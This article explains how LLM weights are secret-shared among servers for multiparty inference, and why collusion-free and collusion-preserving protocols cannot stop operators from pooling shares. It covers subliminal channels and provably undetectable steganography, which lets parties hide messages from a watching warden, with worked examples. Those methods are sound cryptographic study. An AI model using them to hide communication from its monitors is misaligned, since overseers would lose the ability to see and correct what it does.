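# Collusion-free and collusion-preserving protocols, and why they cannot stop servers from pooling shares of model weights

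## Splitting model weights among servers that are assumed not to collude

The weights of a neural network are the numbers set during training, billions of them in a large language model. Anyone who copies them can run the model, so the developer that owns them has reason to hide them even from the servers it rents. One way is secret sharing, in which the developer splits each weight into pieces, called shares, and gives each share to a different server. The shares on any one server look like random numbers. The servers can still run the model together through multiparty computation, a family of protocols that let several parties compute a result from private data without revealing that data to one another.

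A group of servers large enough to recover the model weights is called a qualified set. If its members pool their shares, meaning they combine them without permission, they have the model. Collusion-free and collusion-preserving protocols are designed to stop participants from coordinating through the protocol's own messages, but they cannot stop the servers' operators from sending each other shares by email or any other outside channel.

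### Additive and threshold sharing

The simplest scheme is additive. To split a weight of 42 among three servers, the developer works modulo 100, keeping only the last two digits of each result. The developer draws two random numbers from 0 to 99, say 17 and 88, and then picks 37 as the third because 17 + 88 + 37 = 142, which is 42 modulo 100. Each server gets one of the three numbers.

Suppose the first two servers pool their shares, which add up to 105, or 5 modulo 100. They now know that the secret is 5 plus the third server's share, but that share could be anything from 0 to 99, and so could the secret. They have learned nothing about the secret, and more computing power would not help. If the third server joins them, they can add its share to get the weight. *MPC-Minimized Secure LLM Inference* (Rathee, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes the scheme for any number of servers *n*, where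 any *n* − 1 shares reveal nothing and all *n* sum to the secret.

Additive sharing needs every server's share, so if one machine is lost, the others cannot recover the weights. Adi Shamir's threshold scheme of 1979 lets the developer choose how many shares are enough. When two are enough, the scheme uses the fact that two points determine a straight line but one does not. If the secret is 7 and the arithmetic is modulo 11, the developer draws a random slope, say 3, which gives the line *f*(*x*) = 7 + 3*x*. Server 1 receives *f*(1) = 10, server 2 receives *f*(2) = 13, which is 2 modulo 11, and server 3 receives *f*(3) = 16, which is 5. The secret is the height of the line at *x* = 0.

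Server 1 has only the line's height at *x* = 1, which is 10. Exactly one slope fits each possible secret from 0 to 10, and the developer drew the slope at random, so server 1's share reveals nothing about the secret. Servers 1 and 2 together can calculate the slope. The height goes from 10 to 2 in one step, which is a rise of 3 modulo 11, so the height at *x* = 0 is 10 − 3 = 7, and this is the secret. Any other pair of servers can recover it in the same way. For a threshold of *t* servers, the developer replaces the line with a random polynomial of degree *t* − 1. Any *t* shares determine the polynomial, but *t* − 1 shares leave every secret equally possible.

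*PUMA* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2025), a system for running language models on shared weights, uses a third arrangement, replicated sharing. The developer makes three additive pieces, such as 17, 88 and 37, but gives each server two of them: (17, 88), (88, 37) and (37, 17). Each server still lacks one piece, but any two servers have all three, so the qualified set shrinks from three servers to two. In return, multiplication becomes much more efficient. Real weights are fractions, so the system first turns them into whole numbers. For its largest model, it multiplies each weight by 2^18, rounds, and works modulo 2^64.

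### Running a network on shares

In Dong and colleagues' design, the developer splits the model into shares once, and the three servers reuse those shares for many queries. A client splits its prompt in the same way and sends the shares to the servers. At each layer, the servers use their shares of the layer's weights and of the previous layer's output to compute shares of the new output. After the last layer, they send their shares of the answer to the client, and only the client combines them.

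Servers can add two shared numbers without exchanging messages, because if each server adds its share of one number to its share of the other, the results are shares of the sum. They can also multiply a shared number by a public one without messages. Multiplying two shared numbers, such as a secret weight and a secret activation (a number passing through the network), takes some communication. *SecureRouter* (Zhang, Zheng and Lou, 2026) describes the usual method for two servers, which relies on a "Beaver triple", three numbers *a*, *b* and *c* = *ab* that the servers hold in shared form before the computation begins.

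Say the weight is 6 and the activation 9, again modulo 100, and the triple is *a* = 20, *b* = 31 and *c* = 620, or 20. Neither server knows any of these values. Working on shares, the servers compute the two differences 6 − 20 and 9 − 31 and exchange their parts, so both now see 86 and 78. Call these ε and δ. The product is

*c* + ε*b* + δ*a* + εδ = 20 + 66 + 60 + 8 = 154, or 54,

and each server can work out its own share of it, because ε and δ are public and the rest is in shares. The numbers 86 and 78 give nothing away, since *a* and *b* were random.

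It matters who supplies the triple. A dealer who knows that *a* is 20 needs only the masked value, 86, which either server can pass on. Adding 20 to 86 modulo 100 gives the weight, 6. The dealer and one server can therefore recover a weight that would otherwise take both servers to recover.

Replicated sharing needs no dealer for this step. Each number is the sum of three pieces, so multiplying two numbers gives nine products. Each server holds two pieces of each number and can compute three of these products on its own. It adds the three, masks the total with a random number, and sends the result to one neighbour; the three servers' masks cancel out. Each output of a linear layer is a sum of many such multiplications, so a server can do all its multiplying and adding locally, even when the weights are secret, and then send one masked number per output.

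The operations between the linear layers take the most computing resources. Softmax, which turns a list of scores into proportions, needs exponentials, division and a search for the largest score. Dong and colleagues replace SiLU, an activation function used in many models, with a function in four parts. It is zero below −8, equals the input above 4, and is a polynomial on each of the two intervals in between. The servers have to apply the right part without learning which one it is.

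*FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) does this with keys that a dealer hands out in advance. The two servers reveal the activation plus a random mask, and each evaluates its keys on that masked number to get shares of the right polynomial's coefficients. Every mask must be fresh, because if two activations had the same mask, subtracting their masked numbers would reveal the difference between the activations. Rathee and colleagues found that non-arithmetic operations like these took over 88% of both running time and traffic in the fastest settings, for an input of 2,048 tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes).

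### What it costs, and whose weights stay hidden

Dong and colleagues found that LLaMA-7B, a model with seven billion parameters, took 200 seconds and 1.8 gigabytes of traffic to produce one token after an eight-token prompt. A second token took another 164 seconds and about 2 gigabytes. At that pace, a 100-token reply would take more than four and a half hours. Splitting the model hardly affected the quality of its output, which matched the ordinary model's text for over 20 tokens.

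Zhao and Fang (2026), in *Secure Outlier-Aware Large Language Model Inference*, applied secure inference to a larger model, Mixtral 8x7B, which has about 47 billion parameters. They noticed that the protocols for nonlinear functions have to cover a very wide range of inputs because of a few extreme activations, and that these occur mostly at particular tokens, such as full stops and line breaks. Putting those tokens in front of the prompt confines the extremes there and allows more efficient protocols. This cut the traffic for Llama2-7B from 702 to 261 gigabytes.

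| System | Model | Prompt | Time for one pass | Data | Who can read the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues | LLaMA-7B | 8 tokens | 200 s | 1.8 GB | No server alone |
| Zhao and Fang | Llama2-7B | 512 tokens | 194 s | 261 GB | The provider |
| Zhao and Fang | Mixtral 8x7B | 512 tokens | 668 s | 984.5 GB | The provider |
| Ma and colleagues | LLaMA-3.1-8B | 64 tokens | 10.6 s | 160 GB of advance key material, plus live traffic | Everyone, by default |

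The rows are not directly comparable because the prompt lengths and hardware differ. Dong and colleagues used CPUs, while the other two teams used GPUs. The 10.6 seconds also exclude the time spent preparing the keys, which can be used for only one pass.

For a developer worried about its weights, the last column of the table matters more than the speed. Zhao and Fang's protocol runs between a user and the model provider, which has the weights in the clear. It hides the weights from the user and the prompt from the provider. Ma and colleagues treat the weights as public unless stated otherwise, although their method also works on top of layers with secret-shared weights. Of the three systems in the table, only that of Dong and colleagues was measured with the weights split among servers that may not see them, using a model with seven billion parameters. Zhang and colleagues also split models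 between two servers, but they use the far smaller BERT models. Even BERT-base can take more than a minute under multiparty computation, compared with less than a second without it.

Much larger models appear in the literature on private inference, but nearly always ones whose weights anyone can download. *Private and Verifiable Outsourcing of Open-Weight LLM Inference* (Gupta, Katz and Miers, 2026) lets a client use Llama 2-70B with 179 megabytes of local storage. *Maverick* (Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues, 2026) reaches 400 billion parameters in a mode that checks the server's work but does not hide the prompt. The paper compares Maverick with MOSAIC, which does hide a 72-billion-parameter model from the graphics processors that do most of the arithmetic. MOSAIC uses a trusted processor to mask the work it sends out, so no separate parties hold shares they could pool.

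*From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reviewed eight cryptographic inference protocols and found that only two had run on a model with seven billion parameters or more, with latency still orders of magnitude higher than in ordinary inference.

The test conditions also fit poorly with the assumption that the servers do not collude. Dong and colleagues want the three servers to be at different cloud companies, such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but they ran their test on three Alibaba Cloud machines with a round-trip time of 0.15 milliseconds. Servers at independent companies would usually be further apart, and the extra delay adds up when every layer needs several exchanges. Ma and colleagues project that BERT-large would take 23.4 seconds with a 4-millisecond delay and less bandwidth, compared with 8.5 seconds on a local network. Sending Zhao and Fang's 984.5 gigabytes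 over a one-gigabit line would take more than two hours.

Adding servers could make pooling harder by increasing the number that must combine their shares to recover the weights. *High-Throughput and Scalable Secure Inference Protocols for Deep Learning* (2026) covers neural-network inference among 11, 21, 31 and 63 parties. The experiments used eleven machines, all rented from Alibaba Cloud, so some parties in the larger groups must have shared a machine.

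### What the security proofs assume

Proofs about such systems compare the protocol with an imaginary arrangement in which a perfectly trustworthy party runs the model. This party, called the ideal functionality, takes the weights from the developer and the prompt from the client, gives the client the answer, and tells the servers nothing. A protocol is secure if a corrupted server learns no more from taking part in it than it would in the imaginary arrangement.

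To make "no more" exact, the proof supplies a simulator. This is an algorithm that receives only what the corrupted server would have had in the ideal case and then fabricates a record of everything that server sees in a real run. In the definition that Dong and colleagues use, there must be an efficient simulator *S* for each server *i* such that

{view_i(*x*), output(*x*)} ≈ {*S*(*i*, *x*_i, *F*_i(*x*)), *F*(*x*)}.

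The left side contains the server's real view of the protocol and the real outputs. On the right, *F* is the ideal functionality, and the simulator works from the server's own input *x*_i and output *F*_i(*x*). ≈ means no efficient test can tell the two sides apart. In the multiplication above, the simulator would write two random numbers where the real record has 86 and 78. A server learns nothing from received messages that it could have generated itself.

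Where a protocol tolerates several corrupted parties, the standard model puts all of them under one attacker, the monolithic adversary, who sees everything they see and directs everything they do. Rathee and colleagues describe an adversary of this sort: it controls an unknown subset of the participants, and the setting fixes how large the subset may be. One attacker is the cautious choice for secrecy, since parties that share all they know can work out anything they could have worked out separately. (Work on collusion replaces this attacker with local adversaries, one for each corrupted party.)

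The cap on the corrupted subset is unavoidable because a simulation proof cannot cover a qualified set, meaning a set of servers that together hold enough pieces to reconstruct the weights. Two of Dong and colleagues' three servers, for example, jointly hold all three pieces of every weight. A simulator for that pair would have to produce pieces that add up to the real weights, but it gets no information about them from the ideal functionality. Dong and colleagues therefore allow one corrupted server out of three, and Ma and colleagues allow one out of two.

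Both teams also assume that corrupted servers are "semi-honest", meaning that they follow the protocol but try to learn what they can from it. Stronger protocols catch servers that deviate, but this does little against pooling, because two operators can send every message correctly and later combine their shares.

The theorems assume non-collusion, so the argument for it has to come from elsewhere. Dong and colleagues justify it in one sentence, saying it is reasonable to assume that big cloud vendors will not collude to reconstruct a client's information. Capano, Böhler and Weggenmann (2026), in *SPRINT*, point out that spreading the computation over several providers removes single points of failure and limits the damage from a breach at one of them, and a thief who breaks into one company gets only noise. But the vendors' reputations protect the weights only as long as pooling would be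 noticed or would not be worthwhile. Belikov and Fedotov (2026), who offer a hardware-based alternative in *Good-Enough LLM Obfuscation (GELO)*, consider the assumption difficult to satisfy in many practical deployments.

*More is Merrier* (Gong, Henry and colleagues, 2022) argues that the entire field of multiparty computation rests on non-collusion, and calls the assumption an Achilles' heel for wide adoption. The paper studies private information retrieval, in which a client fetches an entry from a database held by several servers without revealing which entry it wants. The servers can collude over covert or anonymous channels to reconstruct the query, without the protocol detecting it and without needing to recognise each other. The paper concludes that this problem is impossible to solve within the retrieval protocol. The same reasoning applies to weight shares, because servers can combine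 them without sending any protocol messages.

Gong and colleagues use fees and penalties to deter collusion. A colluding server that reports the others first escapes the penalty, while the others pay it and lose their fees. For a single query to *k* servers, in the worst case, the fee plus (*k* − 1)/*k* of the penalty must exceed the secret's value. These sums can be small for one database query, but model weights are much more valuable. The scheme handles repeated queries by spreading them over many servers so that none holds much worth selling, but model weights stay the same from one query to the next. Gong and colleagues also acknowledge that the payments don't deter a coalition whose members trust each other completely, since none of them would report the others.

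## How a protocol's own messages can carry hidden communication

Servers that run a model together exchange messages constantly, and most of these look like random numbers. Two corrupted servers can use that randomness to hide communication in messages that everyone else accepts as valid. Cryptographers call this a subliminal channel. Gustavus Simmons introduced the idea in 1983 with a story about two prisoners who need to plan an escape but can only send messages through the warden. The warden reads every message and passes on only those that look innocent, so the prisoners have to hide their plan in readable, harmless text.

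The problem came from arms control. *The history of subliminal channels* (Simmons, 1998) recounts that in 1978 the United States was considering a protocol that would let the Soviet Union count the Minuteman missiles in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. Each message needed a digital signature that the Soviet Union could check and the United States could not forge. Simmons found that such signatures could hide extra information, and ten hidden bits would be enough to identify a single silo, since 2^10 is 1,024.

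*The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) describes a one-bit hidden channel. Suppose a cipher has two valid encryptions of every message. The warden decrypts whichever one arrives, finds the expected text and passes the ciphertext on. The receiver also checks which encryption the sender used, and reads one as 0 and the other as 1.

### What a hidden bit costs

Most encrypted messages have many valid versions, because the sender mixes random numbers into them. *Collusion-Preserving Computation* (Alwen, Katz and colleagues, 2012) gives the simplest way to use this freedom, which is to communicate a bit by sending a valid message that begins with it. The sender cannot set the first bit of an encryption directly, but it can encrypt the same text with new random numbers until the first bit is right, which takes two tries on average.

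To hide *k* bits in one message, the sender re-encrypts it until the first *k* bits of the ciphertext match them. Each try succeeds with probability 2^−*k*, so this takes 2^*k* tries on average. Ten bits take about a thousand encryptions, twenty take about a million, and forty take about a trillion. Sending one bit per message takes far less computation, since twenty bits then need only twenty messages and about forty encryptions.

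Dedić, Itkis and colleagues (2008) proved in *Upper and Lower Bounds on Black-Box Steganography* that a sender who can only draw samples of ordinary messages needs at least *c* × 2^*w* samples to hide *w* bits per message reliably and undetectably. The value of *c* approaches 1/(2*e*), or about 0.18, as the method approaches perfect reliability and undetectability. Their own method uses 2^*w* samples, so such a sender cannot do much better.

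The sender avoids this exponential work if it can choose the random part of a message directly. When the developer split 42 into three pieces modulo 100, the first piece could be any number from 0 to 99. A corrupted server that has to split a number this way can encrypt two digits of hidden data so that they look random, use the result as the first piece, and calculate the last piece as usual.

Simmons found a similar opportunity in a signature scheme by Taher ElGamal. In a toy version with arithmetic modulo 11, the signer's secret is 3 and its public key is 2^3 = 8. To sign the message 4, the signer picks a random number *r* that has no factor in common with 10, computes *x* = 2^*r* modulo 11, and finds a *y* that solves

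4 = 3*x* + *ry* (modulo 10).

The signature is the pair (*x*, *y*). To hide the number 7, the signer uses 7 as *r*, which gives *x* = 7 and *y* = 9. Anyone can check the signature with the public key, because 8^7 × 7^9 and 2^4 both equal 5 modulo 11. An accomplice who knows the secret 3 can recover the 7 by putting *x* and *y* into the equation and solving for *r*.

The hidden number can be about as long as the visible message, but the accomplice needs the signer's secret key and can use it to forge signatures. By 1998, Simmons estimated that the most popular signature schemes could conceal a couple of hundred bits per signature, compared with a couple of bits in the earliest channels.

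### Why honest parties cannot detect it

A sender that hides each bit as the first bit of a visible message might give itself away, because a hidden run of zeros would make every visible message begin with 0. Hopper, Langford and von Ahn, in *Provably Secure Steganography*, avoid such patterns with a key that the sender and receiver share in advance. The sender draws an ordinary message and feeds it, together with a counter, into a keyed function that outputs 0 or 1. The sender sends the message if the output matches the bit to be hidden, and otherwise draws another. The receiver applies the same function to recover the bit. To anyone without the key, the function's outputs look like coin tosses, so the messages the sender selects look like any others.

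Hopper and colleagues proved that their method works on any channel where each block of communication has a min-entropy above one bit, meaning that every possible value has a probability below one half. The proof assumes the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. *Hard Communication Channels for Steganography* (Berndt and Liśkiewicz, 2016) showed that undetectable hidden communication does not require one-way functions, as Hopper and colleagues had thought it did. One-way functions are still sufficient, at least for hiding a number of bits per message that grows with the logarithm of the key's length.

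The colluding parties do not need to have met. In *How to Subvert Backdoored Encryption*, Horel, Park and colleagues (2018) imagine a government that makes its citizens use an encryption scheme to which it holds all the keys. Two strangers exchange ordinary encrypted messages and compare each consecutive pair as numbers, writing down 1 if the first is larger and 0 if it is not. This produces a string of random bits, which the government can also work out. The strangers use the string to set how they will read hidden bits from later messages. They use those hidden bits to run a key exchange, a standard way to create a secret key over an open line. The government can read the key-exchange messages, but they look as random as the bits it would extract from innocent traffic. Once the strangers have a key, they can hide any message. The method works with any encryption scheme that is secure against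 outsiders, as long as the senders choose their own randomness.

Lepinski, Micali and shelat (2005), in *Collusion-Free Protocols*, described a dilemma for protocol designers. A secure protocol needs randomness. For example, if a public-key scheme always encrypted the same number in the same way, an eavesdropper could encrypt every likely number and look for a match. But if messages contain enough randomness, nobody can detect hidden communication in them. This second claim assumes that one-way functions exist, but ordinary encryption with a short, reusable key relies on the same assumption, so a designer can hardly hope that it is false. Lepinski and colleagues chose to prevent hidden messages rather than detect them, by leaving each sender only one acceptable message.

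### Why broadcasting every message does not help

Private channels between parties are a risk because nobody else sees the messages sent through them. But making every message public would not let honest parties recognise hidden communication in those messages, and it would create another problem by giving all the corrupted parties the same view of the protocol.

Lepinski and colleagues demonstrate this with a card game. A trusted dealer gives player 1 three cards, each red or black with equal probability. Only player 1 sees the cards. Player 1 publicly guesses the colour of card 1, then player 2 guesses card 2 and player 3 guesses card 3. The dealer then announces who was right.

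Suppose players 1 and 2 are corrupt but cannot talk during the game. They cannot both be sure of winning. Player 1 can guess correctly every time, but its guess then reveals only the colour of card 1, so player 2 will be right half the time. If player 1 instead announces the colour of card 2 as its guess, that helps player 2, but player 1's guess is no better than chance.

If the dealer is replaced by a protocol in which every message is a public broadcast, players 1 and 2 can agree before the game on a single program to play for both of them and on the random numbers it will use. Each player runs a copy, feeds it all the broadcasts, and sends the messages it prescribes for that player. The two copies have the same random numbers and inputs, so they are always in the same state. Any encrypted broadcast that lets player 1 learn the cards also lets player 2 learn them, because player 2's copy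 has the same decryption keys. Both players can therefore guess correctly every time without hiding anything in their messages during the game.

This game therefore has no collusion-free protocol that uses only broadcast. A collusion-free protocol lets the players communicate no more than the ideal functionality would. The argument does not depend on any cryptographic assumption. Some physically private channel is necessary, and Lepinski and colleagues use sealed envelopes.

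### Shared randomness, aborts and timing

Even without hidden messages, a protocol can help parties coordinate by generating random values that several of them see, which Alwen and colleagues call "randomness pollution". When the two servers multiplied 6 by 9 on shares, both saw the masked values 86 and 78. They could both act on such a number without either server hiding a message in it. Two bidders in an auction, for instance, could agree to compete for one licence if a public random number is even and for another if it is odd. An ideal functionality that reported only the auction's result would not give them this shared randomness.

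A party can also signal by quitting. In a protocol with 1,024 rounds, the party's choice of when to stop can convey about ten bits, the base-2 logarithm of the number of rounds. *Collusion-Free Multiparty Computation in the Mediated Model*, by Alwen, Katz and colleagues, shows how to cut this to a single bit.

Timing can carry information whatever the messages contain. A server could reply after 10 milliseconds to signal 0 and after 20 to signal 1. Lepinski and colleagues acknowledge that their protocols do not prevent such signals, nor physical ones such as winking and coughing. Parties without a common clock can also use the order of events, because each visible step of the protocol shows them how far the others have got.

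### Why games and auctions revived the problem

Cryptographers long paid little attention to subliminal channels outside signature schemes. Alwen and colleagues suggest in their paper on multiparty computation that this was because the standard definition of security assumes a single, "monolithic" adversary who already coordinates all the corrupted parties. A hidden channel between two of those parties gives the adversary nothing new, so a protocol can contain many such channels and still meet the definition.

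Games are different because their rules often depend on the players acting separately. Two poker players who secretly tell each other their hands have an unfair advantage. In 1985, Claude Crépeau found ways to limit such coalitions in poker played by exchanging messages, and asked whether a protocol could eliminate their power. Twenty years later, Lepinski and colleagues answered his question with a protocol that gives the players no way to communicate beyond the game itself, although they can still signal through their bets.

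Auction bids can also carry hidden messages. From August 1996 to January 1997, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) auctioned 1,479 mobile-communication licences over many rounds, publishing every bid and the bidder's name. Cramton and Schwartz (1999), in *Collusive Bidding in the FCC Spectrum Auctions*, found that some companies appeared to use the last three digits of their bids to send messages. For example, USWest and McLeod were competing for Rochester, Minnesota, which was market number 378. In round 59, USWest placed a bid ending in Rochester's number, $313,378, for Waterloo, Iowa, where McLeod had led with $287,000.

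McLeod retook Waterloo with a bid of $345,000 but also bid for Rochester again. In round 64, USWest bid $62,378 for Marshalltown, Iowa, another licence that McLeod wanted, and $1,059,000 for Rochester. This time McLeod did not bid again for Rochester, and USWest won the licence.

Only six of the 153 bidders regularly signalled or retaliated in this way, but they won about 40% of the spectrum, measured by the population it covered. On two of the three blocks of licences, they paid $2.50 per person covered, while the other bidders paid $4.34. Individual signals are harder to link to lower prices, because licences won after successful signalling were not noticeably cheaper than the market's characteristics would predict. Cramton and Schwartz think this comparison understates the harm, since companies may signal most where competition is fiercest, and the threat of retaliation may lower prices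 elsewhere. They also stress that their evidence is circumstantial and that the apparent signals could be coincidences.

A collusion-free protocol would not have stopped this signalling, because the companies put their messages in the bids themselves, which an ideal functionality for the same auction would also have published. The FCC instead changed the rules from its sixteenth auction, making bidders choose from a fixed menu, at first of nine amounts (Bajari and Yeo, 2008, *Auction Design and Tacit Collusion in FCC Spectrum Auctions*). A choice of nine amounts can carry only about three bits, compared with about ten for three free digits.

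Bidders could still signal by their choice of licence. In a 2006 auction, Cavalier Wireless bid for Hawaii, where T-Mobile had been leading. T-Mobile bid for Hawaii again and bid, for the only time in the auction, for Columbia, Missouri, where Cavalier had been leading. Cavalier reclaimed Columbia but did not bid for Hawaii again. For its 700 MHz auction in 2008, the FCC also hid the bidders' identities until the end. Bajari and Yeo compared four auctions and concluded that the new rules probably limited tacit collusion, though the licences and the industry had also changed between auctions.

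A cryptographic auction could undo these precautions. Alwen, shelat and Visconti point out in *Collusion-Free Protocols in the Mediated Model* that bidders might want one because they fear FCC insiders will leak their bids. But if bidders encrypt their bids with fresh randomness, a company restricted to nine amounts can still choose among a vast number of valid encryptions of the same amount and use that choice to send a hidden message.

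## What collusion-free and collusion-preserving mean exactly

Players can signal to each other through the game itself, such as by the amounts they bid, and a protocol can add other ways to signal. To separate the two, cryptographers compare the protocol with an ideal functionality, as in an ordinary security proof, but they give each corrupted party its own attacker and its own simulator.

An ordinary security proof uses one simulator for all the corrupted parties. If two poker players use a protocol's ciphertexts to tell each other their hands, that simulator receives both hands from the ideal functionality and can write a matching record, so the protocol still counts as secure. Canetti and Vald (2012) observe in *Universally Composable Security with Local Adversaries* that assuming a single coordinated attacker can weaken the guarantee, even though it looks like a harder test, because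 the simulator gains the same power to coordinate.

### Players in Faraday cages

In Lepinski and colleagues' 2005 definition, the ideal world is a game run by a trusted party. Each player sits in a "Faraday cage", a metal enclosure that blocks signals, and can communicate only with the trusted party. On its turn, a player sends an action or quits. The trusted party then updates the game and tells each player what the rules entitle that player to know.

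Players can still send messages through their moves. In draw poker, for example, a player announces which of five cards to replace. The player has 32 possible choices, so the announcement can send up to five bits to an accomplice, though choosing cards this way will probably leave the player with a worse hand. Lepinski and colleagues call this game-intrinsic communication, and a collusion-free protocol does not have to prevent it.

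The players are isolated from one another only during the game, so corrupt players may agree on a strategy beforehand and compare notes afterwards. Lepinski and colleagues reason that "no protocol can prevent what may happen outside the protocol", so the ideal world should not rule out this coordination either.

They also remove outside channels from the real world. While the protocol runs, each player, honest or corrupt, can communicate only over the channel that the protocol specifies at that moment. The definition therefore assumes that the players are isolated, and a protocol can meet it without doing anything to enforce that isolation.

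A protocol is collusion-free in this sense if isolated players in the ideal world could have achieved the same result. More exactly, take any group *C* of corrupted players that leaves at least one player honest, and any attacking programs for them, one each. There must be ideal-world attackers, one per corrupted player and unable to communicate during the game, and an efficient function *f* such that

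view_C(real run) ≈ *f*(out_C(ideal run)).

The left side contains everything that the corrupted players saw in the protocol. On the right, out_C contains what the ideal-world attackers wrote down separately, and *f* combines it into one record. (The full definition also compares the state of the game on both sides.)

The function *f* solves a problem with broadcasts. All the corrupted players see the same broadcast ciphertexts, so isolated attackers in the ideal world would have to invent identical ciphertexts without knowing each other's cards. Lepinski and colleagues thought this impossible, so they let *f* produce a consistent record after the game, when the players may talk anyway. Because *f* must be efficient, the players could also work out after an ideal game anything they learn by combining what they saw in a real one.

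### One simulator for each corrupted party

In 2009, Alwen and colleagues defined collusion-freeness for parties that communicate only through a mediator, which the parties trust to prevent collusion. Each corrupted party *i* has its own attacker *A*_i. The attackers may plan in advance, but during the run they have no contact except through the protocol.

A protocol is collusion-free under this definition if there are efficient procedures Sim_1, ..., Sim_n, one for each party, that turn attackers into simulators. For every set *I* of corrupted parties and every choice of attackers, the simulators *S*_i = Sim_i(*A*_i) must satisfy

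{ideal(*S*_i for all *i* in *I*)} ≈ {real(*A*_i for all *i* in *I*)}.

Each side lists the results for all parties together. An honest party's result is its output. A corrupted party's result is everything the attacker saw in the real run, or whatever the simulator wrote in the ideal run.

The results need to be compared together because each record can look right by itself. In the earlier multiplication on shares, a simulator for either server could produce a convincing record by picking two random numbers from 0 to 99 as the masked values. But two isolated simulators would pick the same pair only once in 10,000 runs, while the real servers' records contain the same pair every time. The multiplication protocol is therefore not collusion-free, although it is secure in the ordinary sense. The 2009 definition has no function *f* that could make the two records agree afterwards.

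The simulators must not communicate during the run. If they could, simulator 1 would send simulator 2 whatever attacker 1 had hidden in its messages, and even a protocol full of subliminal channels would satisfy the definition. Lu (2022), in *Security and Privacy of Incentive-Driven Mechanisms*, makes the general point that a channel between simulators would bring back the collusion that the definition should exclude.

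Each simulator must also depend only on its own party's attacker. Suppose attacker 1's program contains the number 7391, which it sends to attacker 2 in a hidden message. A designer who could look at attacker 1's program could build 7391 into simulator 2. The ideal record would then match the real one, and the proof would succeed despite the hidden message. Alwen and colleagues rule this out by requiring *S*_i = Sim_i(*A*_i), so the procedure Sim_2 receives neither attacker 1's program nor the list of corrupted parties.

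This rule matters most for parties that have never met. Alwen and colleagues give the example of a large distributed system that picks participants at random for each run. The corrupted participants may have had no chance to plan together and may have no other way to communicate, so the protocol itself could let them start colluding.

The 2009 definition covers the case where every party except the mediator is corrupt. It still lets a party signal one bit by quitting, but in the ideal world the party must decide whether to quit before it sees any output, so it cannot use the bit to report what it learned from the result.

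### An environment that can carry messages

Under both definitions, the attackers have no outside channel during the run. *Collusion-Preserving Computation*, by Alwen and colleagues, covers the case where they do have one, perhaps a narrow one. It adds an "environment", a program that represents everything outside the protocol. The environment chooses the parties' inputs, sees their outputs and can talk to each attacker at any time, so it can also carry messages between attackers.

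Let π be the protocol and *F* the ideal functionality. The parties run π over a resource *R*, which can be any means of communication, such as a network, a set of envelopes or a mediator. The protocol is collusion-preserving if there are independent procedures Sim_1, ..., Sim_n such that, for all attackers *A*_1, ..., *A*_n and every efficient environment *Z*,

exec(π, *R*, *A*_1, ..., *A*_n, *Z*) ≈ exec(*F*, Sim_1(*A*_1), ..., Sim_n(*A*_n), *Z*).

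Here exec is the environment's final output, in effect its guess about which of the two worlds it is in. The simulators must work for every environment, whether it carries no messages, a few bits or entire files.

If the environment carries *c* bits between the attackers, the protocol must not let them communicate more than those *c* bits plus whatever *F* allows. To see why the formula implies this, suppose *F* allows no communication. The environment gives attacker 1 a random 100-bit message, carries 60 bits of attacker 1's choice to attacker 2, and requires attacker 2 to output the whole message. In the ideal world, simulator 2 receives only those 60 bits, so it outputs the correct message with probability at most 2^−40, about one in a trillion. If the protocol helps attacker 2 succeed noticeably more often than that, the environment can distinguish the two worlds.

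Collusion-freeness is the special case of collusion preservation in which the environment does not communicate with the attackers during the run. The environment can give them information beforehand and collect their records afterwards, but it cannot pass anything between them in the meantime. A collusion-preserving protocol must work whether or not the environment communicates during the run, so it is also collusion-free.

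Alwen and colleagues also limit the parties to one copy of each functionality. Other frameworks with an environment usually let a protocol call any number of copies, but that would make it impossible to limit communication. Lu notes that a functionality that carries one bit means something completely different if the simulators can use it without limit.

An environment that carries no messages can still observe the timing of events. Suppose a protocol has three visible steps, and each attacker immediately reports each one to the environment. In the real world, the attackers' reports arrive in a consistent order. In the ideal world, the functionality takes the inputs and returns the outputs in a single exchange, so isolated simulators have no common signal for timing their simulated reports. Alwen and colleagues call the real attackers' extra coordination "synchronization pollution". A silent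 environment cannot detect this coordination because it sees the records only after the run.

The solution hides the intermediate steps from the parties and makes the ideal functionality slightly more permissive. At the start, one simulator chooses the round in which the outputs become available, and the functionality withholds them until then. The simulators can then coordinate when the outputs appear, but nothing else. This makes the guarantee weaker, because corrupted parties can learn from the protocol when the computation finishes.

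### How a channel of λ bits can release 2λ bits

Alwen and colleagues use an example to show that a collusion-free protocol may not be collusion-preserving. Take any collusion-free protocol that runs through a mediator, and let λ be its security parameter, a number that sets the length of its keys, say 128. Then give the mediator two more instructions:

1. If party 1 sends a special message *m* of 2λ bits, draw a random string *r* of λ bits, send *r* to party 1, and store the pair (*r*, *m*).
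2. If party 2 sends a string *r*′ of λ bits, compare it with the stored *r*. If they match, send *m* to party 2. Otherwise, ignore the request.

The string *r* works as a password for the message. Without an outside channel, party 1 cannot pass *r* to party 2, and the parties cannot agree on it beforehand because the mediator draws it during the run. Party 2 can guess, but each guess has a 2^−128 chance of being right, and even a million guesses have only about a 2^−108 chance of succeeding.

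When attacker 1 submits *m*, its simulator replies with a random string, and when attacker 2 submits a guess, its simulator ignores it. The joint record differs from a real one only if a guess is right, so the modified protocol is still collusion-free.

In a talk about the paper, Alwen and colleagues used a functionality that does nothing. Suppose the parties have an outside channel that can carry 128 bits from party 1 to party 2. Party 1 gives the mediator a 256-bit message, receives *r*, and sends *r* over the channel. Party 2 submits *r* to the mediator and receives all 256 bits.

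In the ideal world, the simulators have the same 128-bit channel and a functionality that does nothing. The channel can carry at most 2^128 different strings, but there are 2^256 possible messages. If the environment draws the message at random, simulator 2 therefore produces the right one with probability at most 2^−128. The environment can tell the two worlds apart by checking party 2's answer, so the protocol is not collusion-preserving.

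The factor of two is arbitrary. If the mediator accepted a message of a billion bits, the same 128-bit password would release it, and the simulators without an outside channel would still work. The outside channel could also be another protocol that the parties run at the same time, with the 128 bits hidden in its messages.

These two instructions are contrived, but Lu gives a more natural example of the same problem. Alice and Bob take part in a protocol that broadcasts encrypted messages, so Bob sees the ciphertexts addressed to Alice but cannot read them. If Alice sends Bob her short decryption key over an outside channel, he can read all of them, however long they are.

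### Combining protocols

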